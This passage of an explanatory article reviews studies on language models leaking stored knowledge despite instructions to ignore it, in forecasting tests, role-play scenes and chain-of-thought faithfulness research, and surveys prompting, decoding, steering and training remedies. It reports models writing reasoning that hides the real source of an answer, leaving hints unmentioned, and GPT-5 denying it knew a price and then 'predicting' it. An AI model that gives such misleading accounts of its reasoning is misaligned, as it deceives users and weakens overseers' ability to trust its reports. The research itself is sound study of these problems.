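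On events that neither model could have learned about, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 versus 0.21), so it isn't simply a better forecaster. Each model's accuracy also dropped sharply at its own cutoff, and the two cutoffs fall on different dates.

Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, scoring 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. The paper contrasts this difference of 0.011 with a difference of 0.13 for the models. The 0.13 figure seems to come from prompts without the cutoff, because the paper reports gaps of 0.064 to 0.097 with the cutoff. Those gaps are still roughly six to nine times the human difference.

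Some leaks may also not show up in the gap. Suppose a model is told to use only knowledge from before 2023, but uses news from 2024 to predict an event in 2025. This breaks the instruction but improves the model's score on the later questions, which makes the gap smaller. Gemini 2.5 Pro did something like this when asked about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon. It cited a report from 25 November 2024 in its chain of thought.

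### Two results for reasoning models

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, the three models classed as reasoning models had larger gaps than the other six. The gaps were 0.086 versus 0.064 when the models answered directly, and 0.097 versus 0.067 when they used a chain of thought.

The models' written reasoning gave almost no sign of this. GPT-4o checked the chains of thought on earlier questions and found no facts from after the cutoff in 98.8% of those from the reasoning models and 98.2% of those from the other models. Its judgments matched human ones 94% of the time on a sample of 36 chains, so missed references are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

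For example, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. The model wrote that such ceasefires are rare, started with an estimate of 10% to 20%, and gave a final forecast of 4%. There was no ceasefire. Gemini may have lowered its estimate because its training data included this outcome, or because the war seemed unlikely to end soon. The chain of thought doesn't show which, so evidence for a leak has to come from scores over many questions.

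The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning taught the reasoning models to write reasoning that appears to follow the instruction while still reaching answers they had memorised. Their experiment doesn't test this, and these models may just have memorised more outcomes. The grouping is also doubtful, because it counts two gpt-oss models as non-reasoning although OpenAI released them as reasoning models. The larger gap is therefore weak evidence that training a model to reason makes it worse at ignoring outside knowledge.

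This result still seems to conflict with the success of reasoning models on questions like the one about the Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies. The main reason for the difference is probably that the studies measured different things, as an invented example shows. Suppose an outsider won an election, and a well-informed person beforehand would have given her a 20% chance:

| | Probability that she wins | Predicted winner | Brier score |
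|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the instruction | 95% | The outsider | 0.00 |
| Model with the instruction | 45% | Her opponent | 0.30 |
| Forecaster who doesn't know the result | 20% | Her opponent | 0.64 |

The instruction changes the model's predicted winner, which Gao and colleagues would count as a success. But the model's probability is still 25 points too high, and its Brier score is much better than a forecaster who didn't know the outcome could expect. Reasoning can help a model find the answer people would have given in the past, even though what the model knows still affects its probabilities.

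A model could pass a multiple-choice test by using a fact it was told to ignore. If it identifies 2021 as the date it should ignore, it can choose 2020 for that reason. Its answer depends on having learned the real date, but looks like the answer of a model that never learned it.

### Testing forecasters on past events

Ideally, researchers would test a forecaster on events that haven't happened yet, but the results can take months or years to arrive. Many therefore use past events and try to limit the model to what people knew at the time (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*).

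In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how misleading this could be for an investor. They collected 2,226 US economic figures, stock prices and interest-rate decisions, then asked models to choose the right value and say whether they already knew it or were predicting it. In another version, they added a past date, as in "Assume that today is May 31, 2023."

Adding the date to the prompt cut the share of answers in which GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%, compared with about 27% for guessing. The accuracy figures exclude values that a model could have got right by repeating the previous month's. In one case, with the date set to the end of 2020, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then correctly "predicted" $55.51.

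When the prompt gave a past date, GPT-5 got 83% of the figures right for the period its knowledge covered and 39% for later periods. An investor who tested it on the earlier period would greatly overestimate how well it could predict the future.

Removing the questions whose answers a model claims to know doesn't solve the problem either. Qian and colleagues kept only the earlier figures that GPT-5 said it didn't know, and GPT-5 still got 75% of them right.

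*Simulated Ignorance Fails* recommends testing forecasters only on events after the training cutoff of every model in the comparison. The drawback is that the newest models have the fewest such events, and in finance a few months of results may be too little to separate skill from luck. The leading models in both studies, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be better at ignoring outcomes they already know, but a researcher would have to show this before relying on a past date in the prompt.

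A model's stated cutoff is a rough guide to what it knows. Llama-3.3-70B's cutoff is December 2023, but Qian and colleagues found that its accuracy on their figures fell to chance after mid-2021. Knowledge can also extend past the stated date. GPT-4o's cutoff was October 2023, yet it correctly dated a November 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi when the prompt gave it a later cutoff. Paleka and colleagues note that it could have guessed, because the visit was already under discussion in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, unless a search tool or prompt adds newer information.

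Search tools can leak outcomes even when limited to old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020 and got pages about US politics. That date became important in US politics only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol, so later events probably affected how the search engine ranked old pages.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher reused the question in 2025 because the answer was known by then. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the answer could only be no. A model could work this out from the date of the test without knowing that she had died. To avoid this, Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

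### Characters who know less than the model

A model playing a role must also pretend not to know things, but the fact it must ignore is usually in the prompt, not in its weights. In Zhang's scenes, such as the one with the Spanish-speaking mechanics, a companion asks a game character about speech that the character couldn't understand or hear. The leak figures below already exclude lucky guesses, which were identified using the twin scenes.

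Across 11 open models, the leak was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. In one example, a character claimed not to understand a word and then mentioned the parking lot. When asked separately whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the models correctly answered no in at least 87% of scenes. The leak was just as large in the scenes they answered correctly.

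For speech that the character couldn't hear, two models often misread the scene data, which explains part of their leak.

The size of the leak also depended on the companion's question. In the foreign-language scenes, it was 82 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, but 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it. Some of the leak may therefore come from a tendency to give a helpful answer, but this can't explain all of it, because hidden facts also affected what characters did. When four of the models had to choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points.

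Zhang suggests that the models are following a convention in fiction, where writers often translate foreign speech for the reader. When the models wrote the character's line as the scene's author, they leaked almost as much as when they played the character, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Five of the six leading commercial models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, did far better. They leaked at most 9 points in the main tests and still used facts that the character was allowed to know in about 99% of replies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked 26 points when the scene data only listed the languages the character knew, but 3 points when it used more reasoning effort. Reasoning rarely helped the open models, although it cut one model's leak for unheard speech from 73 points to 18.

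Good results in one format didn't always carry over to another. Changing only the character description raised the leak of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, from 9 points to 68. When Zhang changed the description, layout, general instructions and question together, the leak rose from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other four commercial models stayed at or below 1 point.

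The most reliable remedy was to replace the hidden event with what the character could observe, such as someone seeming to put something away. This cut the open models' average leak to zero. A game developer can do this because the hidden fact is in the prompt, but a forecaster can't remove an election result from a model's weights by editing the prompt.

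## What written reasoning reveals about the source of an answer

As the forecasting tests suggested, a model can write reasoning that seems to obey a context-only instruction while its answer depends on stored knowledge.

An answer has context faithfulness if it agrees with the text and goes no further. A chain of thought has reasoning faithfulness if it gives a true account of what produced the answer. A reply can have either without the other, as these invented replies about the capital of France show:

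| The text | What the model writes | What produced the answer | Context faithfulness | Reasoning faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | The text gives Paris, so the answer is Paris. | The text | Yes | Yes |
| The capital of France is Paris. | The text gives Paris, so the answer is Paris. | Memory | Yes | No |
| The capital of France is London. | The text gives London, but the real capital is Paris, so the answer is Paris. | Memory | No | Yes |
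| The capital of France is a large city. | The text gives Paris, so the answer is Paris. | Memory | No | No |

The replies in the first two rows are identical, so distinguishing the two cases requires an experiment, such as altering the text. In the third row, the model uses outside knowledge despite the instruction, but its reply discloses this. A reader can catch the false claim in the fourth row by checking the text, which does not mention Paris.

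### The argument from clean steps

Someone who reads a tidy chain of thought might argue like this:

1. The user told the model to use only the text.
2. Every step the model wrote cites the text.
3. Therefore, the answer rests on the text.

The first statement describes only the user's request, which models don't always follow. The request can also make reasoning that cites only the given text weaker evidence that the answer came from that text. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, includes a prompt that tells a model to "Use ONLY the provided context" and to base its explanation only on that context. A model that answers from memory can still obey the rule about explanations by finding a sentence in the context that supports its answer. The prompt also asks for the answer before the explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer.

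As an invented example, suppose half of a model's answers come from the text and half from memory. The model writes clean steps for 98% of the answers from the text and 90% of those from memory. The chance that an answer with clean steps came from the text is then 98 / (98 + 90), or 52%, barely above the 50% for all answers. If the model wrote clean steps for only 10% of its answers from memory, the chance would be 91%.

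Readers can check the second statement themselves, though a step can cite the text and still misread it or add to it. Even if both statements are true, the conclusion follows only if the written steps include everything that influenced the answer.

### Checking each step against the text

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built a set of logic puzzles called PrOntoQA in which a program can check every step. In one puzzle, the text states that cats are carnivores, that carnivores are mammals and not herbivorous, and that Fae is a cat. The model has to decide whether Fae is not herbivorous. Because the puzzles use a few simple sentence patterns, the program can translate each sentence of the model's reasoning into logic and test whether it follows from the premises and earlier steps. These are some possible results, with an invented example in the last row:

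| What the model writes after "Fae is a cat" | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Cats are carnivores. Fae is a carnivore. | Follows in one step |
| Fae is a mammal. | Follows, but with a step left out |
| Every carnivore is a cat. | Does not follow |
| Cats have fur. Fae has fur. | Does not follow, because the text doesn't mention fur |

The puzzles came in three versions. True worlds matched real biology, false worlds connected real words at random ("All mammals are cats"), and invented worlds used made-up words such as "wumpus". The strongest model tested, a version of GPT-3 from 2022, did much better in true worlds than in the other two. Its accuracy in true worlds didn't drop when proofs grew from three steps to five, while in invented worlds it could fall to chance. This resembles the content effects found with syllogisms. Saparov and He suggest that the model used outside knowledge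 of animals to skip steps.

Step checking catches outside knowledge that the model writes down as a premise, such as the claim about fur. It can't detect knowledge that influenced the proof without appearing in it. The check accepts a jump from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" whether the model used the premise about carnivores or its outside knowledge that cats are mammals.

Memory can also affect which step the model takes next. Most of the strongest model's failures began with a valid step that led away from the answer, and this happened much less often when the premises were true. Outside knowledge about real animals may have helped the model choose a useful premise, but every step in the resulting proof would still follow from the text.

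Someone who only wants to know whether a conclusion follows from the text can accept a proof with no invalid steps, even if the model first guessed the conclusion from memory. But the proof doesn't show that the model could have found the conclusion if the text had described an unfamiliar world. Many tasks also can't be checked this way. For example, a set of newspaper articles doesn't logically imply that a candidate has a 20% chance of winning, so nobody can prove that forecast from the articles.

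### Two ways for memory to affect a clean chain

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the process into two stages:

P(R, A | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

Q is the question, B is what the model already believes, R is its written reasoning and A is its answer. Belief can influence both the reasoning the model writes and the answer it gives after writing that reasoning.

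Suppose one clause of a contract sets a notice period of 30 days and a later clause extends it to 60. A model that has learned that 30 days is usual might cite only the first clause and answer 30 days. The quoted clause is in the contract and supports the answer, but the model's memory influenced which clause it chose. The model might instead cite both clauses, conclude in its written reasoning that the period is 60 days, and then answer 30.

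Wan and colleagues estimated the beliefs of three small models from the answers the models favoured without a chain of thought. They looked most closely at Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When it strongly favoured an answer, its chains of thought were shorter, gave fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives, and were more likely to support that answer. These are only correlations, and easy questions could produce both confident answers and short chains.

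They also predicted that a chain of thought would help more when the prompt supplied the facts needed to answer, because the model would rely less on its own beliefs. This was true for two of the three models. On one set of questions, a chain of thought raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points without the facts and 7.4 with them, but OLMo2-7B gained 3.5 points without the facts and only 2.6 with them.

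### Influences missing from the chain

The simplest way to show that a chain of thought leaves something out is to add an influence and see whether the model mentions it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case, in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) put examples in the prompt that favoured a particular answer. The models gave that answer but gave other reasons for it.

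Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues and repeats its method with 12 open reasoning models:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

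In the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The models Young tested ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%. Young suggests that DeepSeek-R1's rate was higher because the hints were more explicit, the grading was more generous or the model had changed since the earlier study. The choice of grader clearly mattered, since the overall rate for the same 10,276 cases was 69.7% with one automatic grader and 82.6% with another. The exact rates are uncertain, but every model sometimes left the hint out of its written reasoning.

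References to a hint also tended to appear in the chain of thought but not in the final reply. Young searched for keywords linked to each hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. A keyword doesn't prove that the text attributes the answer to the hint, but a reader who sees only the final reply gets much less information.

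A model can quote a hint from the prompt, but stored knowledge is spread through its weights, and it may have no way to tell when that knowledge is affecting an answer. These studies therefore don't measure how often written reasoning omits stored knowledge. They do show that models leave out influences that would be easy to mention, so it is not generally true that written reasoning includes everything that influenced the answer.

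In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem without adding hints. They asked models pairs of questions with opposite answers, each in a separate conversation. One question was whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one chain of thought, the reason it gave was that "south of" means little for places so far apart.

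The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was far more accurate on one question than the other and the error matched a general lean towards yes or no. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Some models gave the same answer to both questions in a pair and justified it with different facts each time, such as two release dates for one film.

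The change in wording may have led the model to recall different facts in some of the unfaithful pairs, but not in all of them. For the typical model, 18% of these pairs used the same facts and changed only the argument.

Each chain in a pair can look reasonable until a reader compares it with the other. The researchers conclude that chains are better for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. Similarly, if a model uses an outside fact in its chain to reach the answer, that is good evidence of a leak, but a chain without outside facts is weak evidence that there was none.

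### Whether the chain determines the answer

Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or added mistakes to them, then checked whether the answer changed. They mostly tested a model with 175 billion parameters. The chain changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. On seven of eight tasks, a chain changed a smaller model's answers more often. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without a chain.

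Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied how this depends on difficulty. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step in its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. These are the shares of continuations that ended in a wrong answer:

| Model | School mathematics | Exam questions in many subjects | Hard reasoning tasks |
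|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma normally got 86.5% of the school mathematics right, 74.8% of the exam questions and 57.9% of the hard tasks. The planted errors had a larger effect on the tasks it found harder. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the only reasoning model of the three, was much less likely to follow the errors.

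The type of error could explain some of the difference, because the researchers changed numbers in the school mathematics but mostly inserted false statements in the other tasks. To check this, they also changed numbers in hard arithmetic problems, and Gemma then gave a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. The 40.9% rate for the hard tasks is probably too high, because automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. In a sample checked by people, the rate was 24% for the hard tasks, 15% for the exam questions and zero for school mathematics.

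If a model ignores an error planted in its written reasoning and still gives the right answer, the answer didn't depend on that step. It didn't necessarily come from memory either, because the question is still in the prompt and the model can solve it again. If the model follows the error, the written reasoning affected the answer, but memory may have affected it too.

*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) found that changing either what a reasoning model had memorised or its reasoning could alter its answer. Answers shifted more often when both changes pointed to the same wrong answer. When the changes pointed to different answers, the result depended on the model and the subject. An experiment showing that written reasoning affects the answer therefore doesn't rule out that the model also used memorised knowledge.

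Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, set a stricter standard. They inserted flawed reasoning at the start of a model's chain of thought. To pass, the model's reasoning had to agree with its final answer unless it explained the change, and the inserted text had to alter either the reasoning's conclusion or the answer. Twelve open reasoning models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because their reasoning and answers didn't agree.

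A model also fails by this definition if it notices the inserted mistake, explains it and keeps its original answer. A careful reasoner should do that, so the 49.7% isn't the share of chains that misstate where an answer came from.

### Conflicts that the user never hears about

In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) studied whether models tell users when a document contradicts what the models know. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on multiple-choice questions that each model could answer from memory at least 80% of the time. They then added a passage supporting a wrong answer and asked for a short justification and a choice.

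One of the medical questions describes a man with a stab wound who needs fluid drained from around his heart. The false document recommends draining the space around the lungs instead, and explains away case details that don't fit that treatment, such as normal breath sounds.

Only about a third of responses to the multiple-choice questions pointed out the conflict between the passage and the remembered answer. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek pointed it out substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. Claude pointed it out more often in the justification, so a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal more than its reply. Models that pointed out the conflict were more likely to give the remembered answer, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed it out and still followed the passage.

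In another experiment, the researchers asked the models for help with realistic tasks, such as updating an emergency department's protocol. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which a user is also least likely to question.

The study's prompts didn't tell the models to use only the text, so it measured their default behaviour. If given that instruction, a model that gave the passage's answer without mentioning a conflict would be doing what the user asked. It isn't known how much the instruction would change the share of responses that mention a conflict.

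### When a chain is informative

Defenders of chains of thought can reply that they are informative when the model needs them to solve the problem, and the results from algebra and hard arithmetic support this. A model that can't do a long base-nine sum in one step has to write down its intermediate results, so if it carries at ten instead of nine, the mistake will be visible.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested how much models' answers depend on each reasoning step by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. This changed the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. It changed only 0.1% of GPT-5.4's answers about whether a review was positive or negative.

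A model may still need its chain of thought even if deleting one sentence from it rarely changes the answer, because the remaining sentences may contain the same information. Kimi-K2.5 scored 94 percentage points higher on mathematics with a chain of thought than without one, yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time.

The researchers also report that Kimi couldn't judge reviews without written reasoning, since it scored 3% when told to answer directly. This is poor evidence that the model needed to reason. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would score about 50%, so most of Kimi's replies were probably in an unusable form.

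The reply is strongest for long problems with unfamiliar content, such as proofs about invented creatures. It is much weaker where outside knowledge is most likely to affect the answer. If a model learned a capital city or an election result in training, it can produce that answer without written reasoning, so it can write reasoning that cites only the text and still give the same answer.

### What a leak shows about a chain

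Suppose an experimenter changes the notice period in a contract from 30 days to 60 and removes every trace of the old figure, but the model still answers 30 and writes that this figure comes from the contract. If repeated tests show that it answers 30 because that is the usual notice period, then outside knowledge has leaked into the answer, and the model's account of where the answer came from is false.

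The leak doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone. It may have written the kind of explanation that usually goes with such an answer, without any record of what produced the answer. The written reasoning may also have affected the answer, since writing "30 days" there makes the model more likely to repeat that figure. The model's reasoning on a long proof could still be accurate.

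If the model had instead written "the contract says 60 days, but 30 is usual, so the answer is 30", it would still have disobeyed the instruction by using outside knowledge, but its written reasoning would have accurately shown where the answer came from.

With forecasts, the leak of outside knowledge showed up only in average scores. When that happens and none of the chains of thought mention the outside knowledge, some of them must be incomplete, but a reader can't tell which ones.

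Finding no leak doesn't prove that a chain is faithful either. If the model answers 60 after the change, its answer depended on the contract. But the model could still have found the figure in one clause and cited another in its explanation.

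## What makes the instruction hold better

A reply can draw on outside knowledge and still look as if it came from the text, so it is better to prevent this than to rely on spotting it. Users can reword the prompt, and developers can change how the software picks each word, adjust the network's internal state, or retrain the model. They can also pass part of the work to another program, or use a model that never learned the facts it would be told to ignore.

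### Rewording the prompt

The simplest change is to ask what someone said instead of what is true. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented each passage as a statement by a narrator named Bob. One passage about the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show named a singer called Bosco in place of Lady Gaga. GPT-3.5 answered Lady Gaga when asked who performed, but Bosco when the prompt began "Bob said" and asked who performed "in Bob's opinion". The rationale is that a model can answer a factual question from memory but has to read Bob's words to learn his opinion.

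They also tried putting up to 16 worked examples in the prompt, either with ordinary passages or with altered ones. These are GPT-3.5's memorisation ratios on altered passages, where lower is better:

| Prompt | No examples | Ordinary examples | Altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| Adds "based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Asks for Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
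| Asks for Bob's opinion and adds an instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

The choice of examples mattered more than the wording. Ordinary examples made the model rely on memory more, probably because it can answer them correctly without reading the passage. Altered examples made it rely on memory less. The model still gave its remembered answer about 93% of the time when the passage supported it, so the altered examples hadn't just taught it to avoid that answer.

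The new wording also helped when the text didn't contain the answer. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "I don't know" for 30.6% of such questions with the plain prompt and 87.8% with Bob and an instruction, and it still got every answerable question right. With the new wording and three examples, Llama-2-7B abstained correctly 91.8% of the time, up from 14.3%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 88.7% to 43.5%.

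These models are old, and newer ones follow a plain instruction much better when the text states the answer outright. The effect of a wording can also vary between tests. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-DPO* that adding "based on the given text" made Llama-3-8B follow altered passages more often on one set of questions (86.3% of answers, up from 60.7%) but less often on another (25.7%, down from 35.8%). Sun and colleagues found that repeating the passage can also make a model rely on it more.

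Asking for Bob's opinion doesn't settle how much background knowledge the model may use. If Bob says Ann was born in Paris, he presumably also thinks she was born in France. Zhou and colleagues didn't test questions that require several steps of reasoning.

### Subtracting what the model remembers

Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, runs the model twice for each token, once with the text and once without it, and combines the scores:

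adjusted score = (1 + *a*) × score with the text − *a* × score without the text

The number *a* sets how strongly to correct for memory. Here is an invented example for the capital of France, with *a* = 0.5 and a text that says London:

| | Score with the text | Score without the text | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0 |
| Paris | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.25 |

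The text raised London's score and lowered Paris's, but not by enough to change the answer. The adjustment enlarges both changes, so the answer becomes London. If these were the only two options, London's probability would rise from 38% to 68%.

The method raised the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, an early model without instruction training, from 9.6% to 37.7% on questions with altered passages. The gain was much smaller for the largest FLAN-T5 model, which was trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on altered passages and fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the original ones.

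Subtraction can cause errors when the text and the model's memory agree. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives the example of a question about who played Dumbledore in the Harry Potter films after the first actor died. The passage names Michael Gambon, which is also the answer the model remembers. The model answers correctly with ordinary decoding, but with context-aware decoding it answers Richard Harris, the actor who died.

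For example, suppose Gambon scores 4.0 both with and without the passage, while Harris scores 3.0 with it and 0 without it, because the passage mentions the first actor. With *a* = 0.5, Gambon stays at 4.0 and Harris rises to 4.5. The method raises the score of whatever the text makes more likely, even if the text doesn't support it as the answer.

Tao and Agrawal's method keeps the model's answer from memory when the model is confident and the text barely changes the probabilities. This helps users who want the truth, but it can make the model break an instruction to use only the text. In one example, the question is when the United States normalised relations with China, and the passage mentions only an announcement in 1978. With their method, the model answers 1 January 1979, which is correct but isn't in the passage.

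The original method doesn't solve the problem of missing facts either. If the text doesn't address a question and leaves the scores unchanged, the formula returns the same scores, and the model answers from memory.

A chain of thought could also weaken the method. Both runs include everything the model has written so far, so once the chain contains "the text gives London", the run without the text also includes that answer. Subtracting its scores would then lower London's score. Shi and colleagues tested summaries and short answers, so their results don't show how much this matters.

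Running the model twice takes more compute for each token. Developers also need access to the scores, which is why Tao and Agrawal couldn't apply the method to GPT-5.2.

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, adapted the method for testing investment decisions on past data. Their version, FinCAD, gives the second run a prompt designed to bring out the model's memory of a share's later price, then subtracts the resulting scores. It corrects more strongly on dates when the model is unusually confident about a company. FinCAD is designed to preserve steady beliefs, such as the belief that Nvidia is a strong company, because they aren't memories of what the shares did in a particular month.

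FinCAD reduced one model's average simulated returns for 2010 to 2020 by 67%, the largest drop among the five models tested. A drop could mean that the method removed remembered prices or that it made the model worse at investing. Results on 2025 data barely changed for the three larger models, which supports the first explanation. In a separate test of 11 models, the correlation between their rankings on old data and on 2025 data rose from 0.78 to 0.85, so some of the distortion may remain.

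### Turning a knob inside the network

To find the number that controls whether a model answers from the text or from memory, Minder and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction. In the France example, the instruction was to follow the context in one prompt and to ignore it in the other. Any difference in the model's internal state therefore had to come from the instruction.

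They ran the model on one prompt while copying in parts of its internal state from the other. Copying the output of the attention heads in layers 12 to 16, at the last token of the prompt, was enough to switch the answer. But "London" became likely only after layer 24. This suggests that the earlier layers determine which source to use and later layers retrieve the answer.

The researchers then looked for a single direction in the internal state after layer 16. They swapped only the part of the state along this direction, and adjusted the direction until the swap reversed the answer as often as possible.

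The direction also worked in the base version of Llama 3.1, which has no instruction training, but only when the prompt included ten examples. Gemma 2 and Mistral have similar directions, but the researchers had to find a separate one for each, so the study doesn't show that a direction transfers between model families.

The study's questions had short answers and needed little reasoning. In one of the harder ones, the model is told that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, then asked which country Tunis is in. In a long problem, a model may need the text for one step and its own arithmetic for the next, and the study doesn't show whether a fixed setting of the knob would help or hurt. The text also always supplied an answer, so the study didn't test whether the knob helps a model abstain when the text has no answer.

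Controlling which source a model uses doesn't make it tell the user about that choice. Assefa and Cho gave a small Qwen model two documents with conflicting answers. Pushing its internal state along one direction raised the share of answers taken from the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Whether the model mentioned the conflict depended on a different direction in a later layer. In 109 cases, the model did not mention the conflict even though the prompt told it to describe any disagreement, and the most effective adjustment made it do so in 46 of them.

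### Training models to follow the text

Bi and colleagues trained models on pairs of replies to the same question. In one example, the text says that the footballer Bobby Moore was American and that the Bosnian politician Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country. The preferred reply uses the text to reach Komšić, and the rejected reply uses real-world facts to reach Charles III.

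The training method, direct preference optimisation, compares the new model with the original one and increases this quantity:

log [P_new(preferred) / P_old(preferred)] − log [P_new(rejected) / P_old(rejected)]

The new model therefore learns to favour the preferred reply over the rejected one more than the original did. These are the shares of answers that followed the text before and after training:

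| Model | One altered fact | Several altered facts in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% → 92.3% | 38.8% → 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% → 69.7% | 21.7% → 48.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% → 78.6% | 14.1% → 46.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% → 74.3% | 10.0% → 54.9% |

The rejected replies seem to have been essential, since training only on the preferred replies raised Qwen2-7B's score on single facts from 24.0% to just 24.8%. The improvement from training on both carried over to altered passages from a different dataset. But even after this training, the models followed the text only about half the time when a question required several altered facts.

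Accuracy on a test of common misconceptions, which gave the models no text to work from, changed by about two points at most. The models still had their stored knowledge, so it could still influence answers that were supposed to come only from a given text.

A drawback is that the training rewards following a false text whether or not the model is instructed to, which is wrong for users who want it to catch errors. Minder and colleagues avoided this by training on both instructions. Bi and colleagues' texts always contained an answer, so the models got no practice at abstaining. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on a wider mix of computer-generated tasks, including texts that are inconsistent or contradict common sense.

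### Training that weakens the link to the text

Training can also make leaks more common while ordinary test scores improve. In on-policy distillation, a small "student" model writes its own answers, and a larger "teacher" model guides it by supplying its own probabilities for each next token. Xu and colleagues used this method to train a model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions about scientific papers, then tested it on original and altered versions of the papers:

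| Training | Correct on original papers | Correct on altered papers | Kept the old answer | Claims supported by the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| Standard distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| Distillation with paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 65.4% |
| Distillation with the key passage marked for the teacher | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% | 76.0% |

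The "kept the old answer" column covers only questions that the model got right with the original paper. Standard distillation raised the rate of keeping the old answer by about 5 percentage points where the untrained model had the weakest preference for that answer, and by about 20 where it had the strongest. When the researchers deleted the evidence from a paper, the share of correct abstentions fell from 22.0% to 14.4%.

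This probably happened because the training papers usually agreed with what the student had already learned, so training did not discourage it from answering from memory. A developer who tested only on the original papers would have seen an improvement and missed the new leaks of outside knowledge.

The researchers trained the student on pairs of papers that supported different answers to the same question. This recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy the student had lost on altered papers, but it still did worse on them than before any training.

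Marking the key passage for the teacher model worked much better, and the student model never saw the marks. But it requires people to find the evidence for every training question first. The student models had at most 4 billion parameters, so both the original method and this fix need testing on larger models.

### Letting a prover judge the argument

A language model can translate a logical argument into formulas and have a prover, a program that applies fixed rules of logic, check whether the conclusion follows. The prover uses only the formulas, so the conclusion's believability doesn't affect the check.

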